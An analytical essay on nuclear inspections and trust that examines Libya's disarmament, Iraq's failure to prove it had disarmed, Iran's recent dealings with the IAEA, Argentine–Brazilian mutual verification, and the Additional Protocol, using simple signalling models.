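The most persuasive evidence of Libya's good faith was that it told the IAEA about a shipping container. In October 2003 the authorities in Italy had seized centrifuge parts from a ship called the BBC China, but they missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004. The people who had searched the ship did not know the container was there, so a government that wanted to save part of its programme could have kept quiet.

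### What Libya left out

Libya did not volunteer everything. At first it told the IAEA that it had turned to Khan in 1995. Members of the network gave a different account, and in 2007 and 2008 Libya revised its own. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that a senior Libyan official had met Khan in January 1984, and that Libya had bought centrifuge information from him after further meetings between 1989 and 1991.

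Libya had also failed to mention designs it acquired in the 1980s for a plant to separate plutonium. Crail reports in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the designs were on microfiche and that the pages on the "core and sensitive parts" were missing. Crail concludes that the omissions did not suggest Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. That seems right, because twenty-year-old meetings are no use for building a bomb. Still, Libya corrected its account only after others had contradicted it, which is a reason for caution about its account of matters nobody else knew about.

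Libya said it had received no weapon documents beyond those it disclosed, and had never acted on those or even checked whether they were any good. The IAEA called this surprising in a country that was spending so much on enrichment, and said it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove that there had been no other documents. Its inspectors looked for work on weapons and found none, and the agency later concluded that Libya lacked the ability to design or make the components.

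In 2008 the IAEA found Libya's statements about its programme as a whole "not inconsistent" with the agency's own findings. The agency explained that this meant it had too little information to confirm the statements but nothing credible against them. It used the stronger term "consistent", meaning that the available information supports what a state has said, for Libya's large purchases of centrifuges, where it had equipment, payment records and witnesses.

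Libya's declaration of its chemical weapons was seriously incomplete. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared weapons that he had kept back, including artillery shells filled with mustard agent. International inspectors had been overseeing the destruction of the declared stock for years, but Libya's cooperation with that work was poor evidence that it had declared everything.

### The assurance dilemma

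Libya gave up its equipment before it had received most of what it wanted in return, so it had to trust the United States and Britain to keep their side of the bargain. A government making a threat has to convince its target that refusing will bring punishment and complying will not. Pauly argues that these two aims conflict, because whatever makes the threat more believable also makes it harder for the target to believe that the punishment will stop if it complies. He calls this the assurance dilemma.

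A threatened state may expect punishment whatever it does. The government making the threat may have other complaints and use the same sanctions to press them. A second government, or a hostile legislature, may act on its own. The concession may also reveal something that invites new threats, a particular danger for a state considering opening up. In 2003, Gaddafi feared that the talks were a trap. As the United States went to war over Iraq's alleged weapons, he told his foreign minister that the Americans would laugh at Libya and document that it had such weapons too.

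Pauly describes how the United States and Britain dealt with each of these fears. They treated the weapons as a separate issue from the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, for which Libya was also under sanctions. Libya could end the United Nations sanctions by handing over two suspects in the bombing, and the American sanctions by giving up the weapons. The two governments hid the talks from Israel, which might have attacked Libya, and from American officials who opposed a deal. They also showed Libya how much they already knew, so that a confession would reveal less.

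After the seizure of the centrifuge parts, John Bolton, a senior State Department official who did not know about the talks, planned a press conference. Instead, intelligence officers flew to Tripoli and told their Libyan counterpart about the seizure in private. Libya let in a technical team within two weeks, but Libyan experts were still evasive about the nuclear programme. In November the Americans handed over a secret recording of A. Q. Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of that programme. When the team returned in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and showed the team the weapon designs.

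It is hard to tell from this sequence whether Libya felt reassured or simply could no longer deny anything. Gaddafi's son said that the discreet handling of the seizure had reassured his father, while a British parliamentary inquiry emphasised that officials had confronted Libya with the evidence. Stronger support for Pauly's case comes from the moments when the threat grew but reassurance did not. After the attacks of September 2001, Gaddafi feared the United States more, yet he expanded the nuclear programme. When American troops captured Iraq's deposed leader, Saddam Hussein, in December 2003, Gaddafi hesitated over an almost finished deal, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, spent half an hour on the telephone persuading him to go ahead. Nobody knows what became of the Libyan government's archives, so this account depends heavily on foreign negotiators and Gaddafi's son.

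Showing a state what others know also makes its honesty harder to verify, because the state can then confess to only that much. Libya's admissions in late 2003 are therefore weaker evidence of its honesty than its report of a container the following March.

### Seven good years and an intervention

Libya's first reward was lenient treatment by the IAEA's board. In a March 2004 resolution, circulated by the United Nations (2004), the board found that Libya had been "in breach of its obligation" over an extended period. The board had to report this to the Security Council, but it did so "for information purposes only" and praised Libya's cooperation.

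By the spring of 2005 President George W. Bush had lifted most American sanctions. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and soon took Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism. In June 2006 Libya and Britain signed a letter in which each promised not to threaten or use force against the other. Libya won a seat on the Security Council in 2007, and in September 2008 Condoleezza Rice became the first American secretary of state to visit Tripoli since 1953. She presented Libya as an example of how the United States would respond to countries that changed direction. In the Nonproliferation Review in 2009, Jonathan Tucker concluded from Libya's chemical disarmament that other governments should stay politically engaged with a former proliferator after it has disarmed.

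In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he sent his forces to crush them. In March the United States, Britain and their allies began bombing those forces. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

The intervention was not a punishment for anything Libya had done with its weapons. Pauly compared several memoirs of the White House debate and found no sign that any of Barack Obama's senior advisers had raised the 2003 bargain. They argued about whether Gaddafi was about to massacre his own people. Obama recalled that only a few younger staff members worried about the message intervening would send to countries such as Iran. This clears the United States of having planned a trap, but it would not reassure a government thinking of disarming, because the promise had protected Gaddafi only until his partners had a strong reason to attack him.

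A second reply is that Libya gave up very little protection, because it was far from having a bomb. It had never enriched any uranium. Islamweb's *Libya Refined a Small Amount of Plutonium in Nuclear Program*, a reposted news report, quotes Gary Samore of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, who said in 2004 that Libya was "still years away" from producing significant quantities. No one knows whether it could have finished a weapon by 2011. It would have needed the missing rotors from a network that Western intelligence had already penetrated. Gaddafi secretly kept chemical weapons, but they did not prevent his overthrow.

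Within days of the first air strikes on Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, and had then attacked it. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's example was a convenient defence of a choice it had already made. But other governments could understand the argument, and American diplomats have had to answer it ever since.

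### Iran as a second test

Gaddafi's death did not stop every government from bargaining. In 2015 Iran signed an agreement accepting limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions, although its supreme leader complained about American "backpedaling". Pauly attributes this partly to better assurances. The United States kept the nuclear dispute separate from its other quarrels with Iran, discouraged Israel from attacking and limited Congress's power to block the relief. He acknowledges that an earlier episode fits his theory badly. In 2003 Iran suspended enrichment and accepted wider inspections with almost no reassurance, apparently because it feared an invasion, though it continued some weapons research in secret.

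In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Trump administration wanted larger concessions. Iran refused, and later enriched uranium to near weapons grade.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The day before the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats cited in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) said the plant may lie in a tunnel network that was among the targets. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

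Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed in July 2025. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspections were a key part of the interim deal meant to end it, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). But Iran insisted on keeping its most important sites closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

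In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto new sanctions. By mid-November inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

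According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to attack again. It has also told the IAEA that it worries about leaks, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The fear is reasonable even if the government is hiding nothing else, because an attacker could use an accurate account of where the surviving uranium is to choose targets. But a government preparing to build a bomb would give the same explanation, so Iran's refusal does little to show whether it is preparing to build one. Unlike a state deciding whether to volunteer access, Iran has a legal duty to let the inspectors in.

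### What doubt about the reward does

The earlier model assumed that a state which passes inspection receives the full benefit of being believed, *B*. Suppose instead that other governments might not deliver that benefit. With the same detection rate of 60 percent and opening cost of 2, a compliant state opens only if it thinks it has at least a 32 percent chance of receiving the benefit. Doubt about the reward therefore deters only compliant states, because a violator already expects to lose by opening and stays closed even when the reward is certain.

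A leader who fears for his life will need much firmer promises. Suppose a compliant government would lose 100 if it were overthrown, ten times what it would gain by being believed. It will stay closed if opening up raises its chance of being overthrown by more than about 6 percentage points, even if it is otherwise sure of its reward. After 2011, a government might well estimate the added risk to be higher than that.

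More compliant states will then refuse, so other governments have less reason to treat a refusal as an admission of cheating. Governments can reduce the problem by trading in smaller steps, with some sanctions relief for each shipment of equipment. A state that gives up everything at once has nothing left to withhold if the other side breaks its word. Sanctions can return within months, as Iran found in 2018, while a centrifuge programme takes years to rebuild.

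## Why did Iraq fail to prove that it had disarmed?

Iraq had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in March 2003, when the United States and its partners invaded believing that it did. It had destroyed its hidden stocks in the summer of 1991, but in secret, and it could never show convincingly that they were gone.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly further than 150 kilometres. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Until Iraq complied, it would remain under the sanctions that had cut off its trade since it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) points out that compliance would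 not end the sanctions automatically. The Security Council would decide whether Iraq had done enough, and several of its members had just fought a war against Iraq.

### The secret destruction of 1991

Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to declare everything at once, because they doubted that anyone could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's powerful son-in-law, overruled them. He told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to write only about activities foreigners already knew about, according to Pauly's chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*. At Rashdiya, Iraqis stripped a centrifuge laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium.

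The cover-up soon began to fail. Inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no use except in a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq also still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors had not found. Declaring them would mean admitting to another lie, but inspectors might find them if Iraq kept them. Iraq got rid of them without telling the inspectors, and destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed it had done so. Several officials later explained independently that they had expected an attack if they revealed more weapons.

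South Africa also dismantled its bombs in secret, but it kept the uranium and its production records. Iraq had burned, blown up or buried its weapons, so inspectors had much less to measure. They tried to account for every warhead by subtracting what Iraq had used and destroyed from what it had made. In an invented example, Iraq made 100,000 chemical shells, fired 80,000 at Iran in the 1980s and blew up the other 20,000. If the count of shells fired could be off by 5 percent, 4,000 shells could be missing and the figures would still seem to add up.

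Iraq eventually complied with the ban on the weapons themselves, except for some missiles that exceeded the permitted range. But for years it kept violating its separate duty to disclose what it used to have, and other governments took the concealment as evidence that it still had weapons.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes the choice Iraq's leaders faced. The Security Council would not lift the sanctions while inspectors had unanswered questions, so continued denial kept the sanctions in place. But each new admission proved an earlier declaration false. Other governments wondered what else Iraq had left out, which made them less willing to lift the sanctions.

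Admitting to one omission could also raise questions about other declarations, because the declarations depended on one another. Iraq had concealed its biological weapons programme within its account of its chemical weapons, so admitting to the biological programme would reopen questions about the chemical one. Even a small correction could raise such questions. The blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* quotes a book by Gudrun Harrer about a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it would only have made them ask what else Iraq had left out.

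In early 1995 inspectors confronted Iraq with strong evidence of the biological programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to it, because he thought France and Russia would then press for relief from sanctions. Kamil warned that a full confession would make the sanctions permanent. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk but denied that it had ever put them into weapons. The denial was hard to believe, since there was little other reason to make them in such quantities.

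In August Kamil fled to Jordan after a family feud. Iraq's leaders did not know what he would reveal, so they decided to disclose everything he knew. Officials packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm. A security officer then hinted that the inspectors should look there, so that Kamil would get the blame.

In a review written after the invasion, the CIA judged that Iraq's disclosures had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. Western analysts had concluded at the time that Iraq was good at hiding things and confessed only when caught. According to passages from the review published by Time, Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" steps towards openness had seemed to confirm that it could conceal banned programmes.

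The inspectors responded to the disclosures by investigating how Iraq had hidden so much, and they asked to visit more military sites and palaces. Iraq's leaders were losing hope that cooperation would end the sanctions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. In a recorded meeting shortly before they left, Saddam assured his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw".

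### Officials who went on hiding things

Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but Braut-Hegghammer found that officials still behaved as if they had something to hide. Senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the orders were real. Some employees hid valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens. A few hoped to profit from them, and others were waiting for the government to fall. Subordinates also feared that Saddam might punish them even for disclosures he had authorised.

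Saddam had trouble finding out what his government was doing. In the years without inspectors, some scientists proposed new weapons projects, and officials turned them down because the projects would violate UN resolutions. Saddam and his senior officials repeatedly asked whether any programmes were active. Braut-Hegghammer thinks these questions show that the leadership could not keep track of its scientists, though an outsider could read them as a sign of interest in weapons. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said Iraq had no weapons.

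The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, portrayed Saddam as far more powerful than Braut-Hegghammer does. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a volume of its 2004 report, describes a ruler who "totally dominated" strategic decisions. Both accounts may be right, because a dictator can set policy alone and still depend on thousands of frightened people to carry it out. But the group relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution and so had reason to blame Saddam. Braut-Hegghammer could also use records that officials had written at the time, before they had this motive.

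Such disobedience raises the false alarm rate, because inspectors may find a hidden document in a country that has no weapons. In the earlier illustrative model, a compliant state gained 6.5 by opening up when the chance of a false alarm was 5 percent. If its own officials raise that chance to 30 percent, it loses 1 by opening up and would do better to stay closed.

Pauly objects that Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In his view, other governments did not see why Iraq was afraid to confess before 1995, or recognise its openness afterwards. Officials' disobedience explains why documents stayed hidden, but not why foreign analysts treated the documents in the henhouse as further evidence against Iraq.

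### How past lies weakened new evidence

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was violating the UN's demands mainly to keep its options open, rather than to hide embarrassing facts about its past. This was a sensible conclusion a few months after the truck convoy, but the agency never seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

Observers are initially more suspicious of a state that has been caught lying, and less confident that inspections would expose it. In the first section's example, where each inspection had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violator, seven clean inspections lowered an observer's suspicion from 50 percent to below 10 percent. If the state's history raises the initial suspicion to 90 percent, getting below 10 percent takes 13 clean inspections. If the observer also thinks the state hides things so well that each inspection has only a 10 percent chance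 of exposing it, it takes 42. An observer who thinks inspections have no chance of exposing the state will stay just as suspicious however many come back clean.

American intelligence came close to reasoning in this last way. Coe and Vaynman note that in 1997, 1999 and 2002 it concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. Analysts had little direct evidence of current programmes, but they did not expect much because Iraq was skilled at concealment. In a later review, the CIA acknowledged that analysts give heavy weight to a record of effective deception.

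### Iran and the spies

A popular explanation for Iraq's secrecy is that Saddam was bluffing. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had lied about the weapons to keep Iran unsure whether he had them, according to the National Security Archive (2013). UN inspectors had suspected as early as 1992 that Iraq did not want its neighbours to see how weak it was. The theory also fits Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which doubt about whether a state is armed protects it when it is not.

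Evidence from before the war gives less support to the theory that Iraq was trying to keep Iran in doubt about its weapons. Pauly found nothing new in favour of it in the Iraqi records. In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered answering American and British accusations by publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers, but objected that this would spread weapons knowledge in breach of Iraq's treaty obligations, expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. Braut-Hegghammer found that only the objection about missiles concerned military security, and that nobody objected on the grounds that Iraq had an active programme to hide. If officials had been trying to keep Iran in doubt, somebody would probably have mentioned it. Saddam's own account is also suspect, because a prisoner might rather say that he had fooled his enemies than admit that he had trapped himself.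 The Iraq Survey Group found that Iran was Saddam's main reason for wanting weapons again, but this doesn't show that he pretended to have them.

Iraq's fear of spies rests on firmer evidence. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had agents on inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The United States was then trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. Inspectors had good reason to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. Inspectors also needed to question the Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes and was in charge of Saddam's personal safety. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' requests would endanger the government.

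Some American intelligence analysts pointed out at the time that Iraq might be obstructing inspectors to protect its ruler, but senior officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered him, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and there would have been no war. They believe that enough inspectors could have satisfied the United States, as the Iraq Survey Group later showed. But the group worked in an occupied country whose leaders were in prison, and no government could offer that much access and stay in power.

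The fear of spies best explains the confrontations over palaces and security offices in the late 1990s. It does not explain why Iraq lied about its biological weapons or destroyed its records, which the cheater's dilemma explains better. It also does not explain why Iraq gave inspectors more freedom in late 2002, when Saddam was in greater danger than ever. By then he probably expected that refusing would bring an invasion sooner.

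### What inspectors found before the war

In November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach of its obligations and gave it a final chance to comply. Iraq had a few weeks to declare everything about its past programmes and anything it had done since 1998. It submitted thousands of pages, but it worried that any mention of equipment with a possible military use would help those who wanted a war. It therefore left out some historical information it had declared before, and critics then accused it of hiding something.

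Inspections resumed on 27 November under the IAEA and UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, which Hans Blix led. Iraqi officials had orders to let inspectors in even without an Iraqi escort, and never to mention nerve gas in their communications. Iraq had no nerve gas, and the second order was meant to avoid misunderstandings, but outsiders saw it as an attempt to conceal evidence.

On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that his teams could inspect sites all over Iraq without notice. By then Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles under their supervision, RFE/RL reported. The missiles exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, so inspectors had found a real violation and were correcting it. ElBaradei said IAEA inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons programme. They had also investigated aluminium tubes that the United States said were for centrifuges, and concluded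 that Iraq had wanted them for rockets (PBS 2003).

Blix was more cautious about chemical and biological weapons. Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain* quotes him as saying that Iraq's recent steps could be called "active" or even "proactive", but that they were not "immediate" cooperation because they came three or four months after the resolution. He expected the key remaining tasks to take months. By 19 March the UN had withdrawn the inspectors for their safety. UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections* reports that Blix told the Council the inspectors' work had "not brought the assurances needed".

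Full openness could have settled some questions better than others. Nuclear weapons require large plants and scarce material, so inspectors had a good chance of showing that Iraq could not be making them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the IAEA reported in 1999 that it had "no indication" that Iraq had kept any practical ability to produce the material for a bomb. Inspectors could also have shown that known chemical and biological plants were idle. But however cooperative Iraq was, they could not have accounted for every old shell, because finding fragments of destroyed weapons in a pit does not rule out that others survive elsewhere.

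In early 2003 Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's chief scientific adviser, suggested several ways to resolve the remaining questions about Iraq's destruction of weapons in 1991. Blix thought they were feasible within months, perhaps weeks. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that these methods could have settled the important questions, though not every detail. The result would probably have resembled the IAEA's findings on South Africa, in which the agency said only that it was reasonable to conclude that the figures were consistent. An observer who trusted Iraq might have accepted this, but the American government wanted certainty.

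### Would any finding have prevented the war?

The United States may not have been willing to accept any evidence that Iraq had disarmed. In 1992 inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region, and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) argues that Bill Clinton's election that year was a missed opportunity, because Iraqi records show that Baghdad was ready to change its approach. But Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that, for political reasons, American leaders could not have lifted the sanctions. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy, which left him little to gain from proving that he had disarmed.

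President George W. Bush said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam needed to go. In July the head of British foreign intelligence returned from Washington and reported that officials there now saw military action as inevitable. In March 2003 the United States gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, and Bush said privately that American forces would invade even if he did. Pauly concludes that by then Saddam probably could not have prevented the invasion.

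In February 2002 Bush suggested that Saddam might change if he thought the United States would overthrow him. According to Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, historians still disagree about whether American threats were a real attempt to avoid war or a way to justify a decision already made. Some scholars think the main motive for the invasion was fear of another attack like 11 September 2001, and others think it was a desire to preserve American dominance. Most of the American records are still secret, so both sides rely on the same small set of documents.

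Debs and Monteiro argue that the war could have been a rational response to uncertainty even though Iraq was not arming. As in the earlier models, the threat of attack deters a government from building a bomb only if its rival is likely enough to detect the attempt. If detection is too unlikely, the rival cannot assume that a lack of evidence means nothing is happening. It may then attack on suspicion alone, even if the government is not building a bomb.

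As in O'Neill's rule for accusing a state, less suspicion is needed to attack when missing a violation would do more harm. If war would do 5 units of harm, raising the harm from an enemy's bomb from 50 to 250 lowers the threshold for attacking from 10 percent to 2 percent. Debs and Monteiro think the attacks of 2001 lowered the American threshold by making leaders fear that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. North Korea was much closer to having a bomb, but attacking it would have been far more harmful because it could have done enormous damage to South Korea.

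Debs and Monteiro were answering David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*. Lake accepts that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay unarmed, but thinks the war also resulted from biased judgments on both sides. He thinks the American government ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes. Debs and Monteiro admit that their theory takes for granted how dangerous American leaders believed an Iraqi bomb would be, and cannot explain that belief.

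The timing of the war also fits their argument poorly. They say the inspections of 2002 and 2003 gave ambiguous results, which was true for chemical and biological weapons. But their theory depends mainly on the fear of a nuclear bomb, and the inspectors' findings on nuclear weapons were becoming clearer just before the invasion. Better information should have made war less attractive. But as Debs and Monteiro told Spaniel, doubts about what Iraq might do later could have been enough to cause the war. Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998 and might do so again, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam had intended to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

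## Does openness reassure when no one has been caught cheating?

Argentina and Brazil began showing each other their most sensitive nuclear plants in 1987. Neither had been caught breaking an agreement, but they were bound by few. Zaccato (2025) explains in *Un arduo camino a la cooperación* that until the 1990s both countries rejected the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. They thought the treaties restricted their independence and preserved an unequal distribution of nuclear technology. Both were enriching uranium in plants outside IAEA safeguards, so other governments had reason to wonder what the uranium was for.

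### Visits between rivals

*The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales, 1995) attributes the nuclear rivalry between Argentina and Brazil more to a wish to keep up with each other than to fear of attack. The two countries had last fought each other in the 1820s. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over the waters of the Paraná river, and a year later their military rulers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. The civilian presidents who followed, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, took this cooperation much further.

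In July 1987 Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. According to the Wilson Center, Sarney sent an envoy to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín that Brazil too could enrich uranium, before Brazil announced it. Alfonsín then visited Brazil's pilot plant at Aramar in April 1988.

A president who tours a plant with a few advisers can't measure how much uranium it has made. Carasales notes that until 1989 the words "inspection" and "control" appeared in none of the documents the two countries signed. But the visits showed each government where the other's plant was and how far the work had gone. The early notice was also more persuasive than a denial would have been, because each government was admitting to a capability its rival might fear, and a government planning a surprise would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

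Brazil did not open everything. Its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme alongside the official one, and Pereira (2017) describes the secret programme as a liability in the relationship. It included a deep shaft, suitable for a nuclear test, at an air force base at Cachimbo in the Amazon. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, visited the base and threw some lime into the shaft. Bandarra (2025) calls this a metaphor for closing a contentious chapter in Brazil's history. The lime did nothing to the shaft, and the ceremony could not show whether Brazil had hidden any uranium. But it publicly committed Collor against the project, which would have made resuming the project more embarrassing.

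### Why it is cheaper to open together

If only one state opens its plants, it gives its rival information and may get nothing back. If the rival opens its plants too, the state gets reassurance in return, and each side can punish a broken promise by closing its plants to the other again.

Taking small steps reduces the risk further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 4 if it and its neighbour both open all their plants but loses 6 if it opens alone. Opening everything at once is worthwhile only if the neighbour is at least 60 percent likely to follow. If the state starts by allowing a single visit and the neighbour does not reciprocate, the state loses only 1 and can stop there. If a neighbour that reciprocates the first visit will also reciprocate the rest, starting is worthwhile when the neighbour is only 20 percent likely to reciprocate the first.

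That condition may not hold. A violator can reciprocate the early visits, which reveal little, and stop before one that would expose it. Small steps therefore make it easier to begin, but they provide little evidence of compliance until they reach places where a violator would risk exposure.

The visits also did little to reassure anyone else. Carasales writes that foreign observers tended to see the cooperation as a way to distract attention from weapons plans. Outsiders could see that the two presidents were satisfied with each other, but two governments that both wanted a bomb might have been too. By 1990 Argentina and Brazil had concluded that other countries would not trust them without formal verification.

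In November 1990, Argentina and Brazil agreed to set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material and a joint agency, ABACC, to run it. A treaty signed in July 1991 formally established the agency and banned peaceful nuclear explosions, because nobody could distinguish a device built for that purpose from a bomb. Both countries had wanted to keep such explosions as an option. That December, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all the countries' nuclear material under IAEA safeguards as well.

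Under ABACC, inspectors from Argentina and Brazil check plants in each other's countries. The agency has carried out more than 3,600 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026). Inspectors from a former rival have a strong reason to look for cheating, and the IAEA's presence makes it harder for the two countries to cover for each other.

Both governments still protected some secrets. Before they fully joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1994, they and Chile had its inspection rules changed, partly because they thought the original ones endangered commercial and technical secrets. Brazil later built a larger enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and put screens around the centrifuges. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the machines, saying it needed to protect a design its navy had developed. The two sides eventually agreed that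 most of the equipment would stay hidden but inspectors could check the uranium entering and leaving. Those checks can show whether uranium has gone missing from the plant, but they reveal less about where the design came from or whether Brazil has similar machines elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much of the trust between the two countries came from nuclear openness. They were integrating their economies at the same time, both had returned to civilian rule, and neither seriously expected a war. Carasales, an Argentine diplomat, also had reason to present the policy favourably. The visits may have worked partly because each government was already inclined to believe the other. Pereira credits the formal institutions of 1988 to 1991 with ending the remaining mistrust.

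### Who adopts the Additional Protocol?

Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT in the 1990s, but neither has accepted the Additional Protocol. The protocol is voluntary and gives inspectors access to undeclared places, so a violator would seem to have more reason than a compliant state to refuse it.

By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). EEAS reports that Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. The states without one include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

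Signing the Additional Protocol has not distinguished compliant states from violators very well. Iran signed it in 2003 while it still had undeclared nuclear work to account for, and Libya signed after confessing to cheating. Argentina and Brazil have refused to sign for decades, yet few governments suspect either of building a bomb.

*Rewriting the Rules of the NPT* (Pfundstein 2006), an undergraduate thesis, offers an explanation based on a signalling model. In the model, signing the protocol distinguishes peaceful states from proliferators only if inspections under it are likely to catch a proliferator and signing brings a reward such as a trade agreement. A state loses little by refusing to sign, because it remains in the NPT and can still import civilian nuclear technology. Pfundstein infers from Iran's signature that Iran thought inspectors were unlikely to catch it. But Iran was already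 under investigation, so refusing might have looked worse than signing. Iran also never ratified the protocol, and applied it only provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021.

Pfundstein proposes expelling states from the NPT if they do not sign by a deadline. In the model, a proliferator then leaves the treaty if it expects inspectors to catch it, and so identifies itself. In practice, a compliant state might also leave, for the same reasons that some compliant states now don't sign. Expulsion would also end the inspections that the treaty requires and the state's promise not to build nuclear weapons.

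States can also wait years for the benefits of adopting the protocol. Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can use a more efficient mix of inspections there. For almost all such states that it recently reassessed, the expected number of visits and other checks in the country stayed the same or fell. Mexico's protocol came into force in 2011, but the IAEA had still not drawn the broader conclusion for it at the end of 2024.

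### When almost everyone signs

As more states adopt the protocol, what other governments can infer from it changes. The table starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a state is cheating and uses invented adoption rates. The middle row is meant to resemble the present. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that 73 percent of states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol at the end of 2024.

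| Stage of adoption | Compliant states that adopt | Violators that adopt | Suspicion of an adopter | Suspicion of a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Widespread | 75% | 40% | 6% | 21% |
| Nearly universal | 95% | 60% | 7% | 47% |

Adoption becomes weaker evidence of compliance here because violators start to adopt too. They have more reason to do so as holding out becomes more conspicuous. This is a weaker version of the unravelling that leaves only empty apple boxes unlabelled. If only 2 percent of violators still adopted when 75 percent of compliant states did, adoption would be even stronger evidence of compliance than at the start.

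Holding out becomes more suspicious as fewer compliant states do it, but little can be inferred about any one holdout from an average over all of them. Pfundstein pointed out in 2006 that a state without the protocol might have rejected it or might not have decided yet. Delay can still explain why some small countries with hardly any nuclear material have not adopted it, but it is a poor explanation for Brazil or Egypt, which have had nearly three decades to decide.

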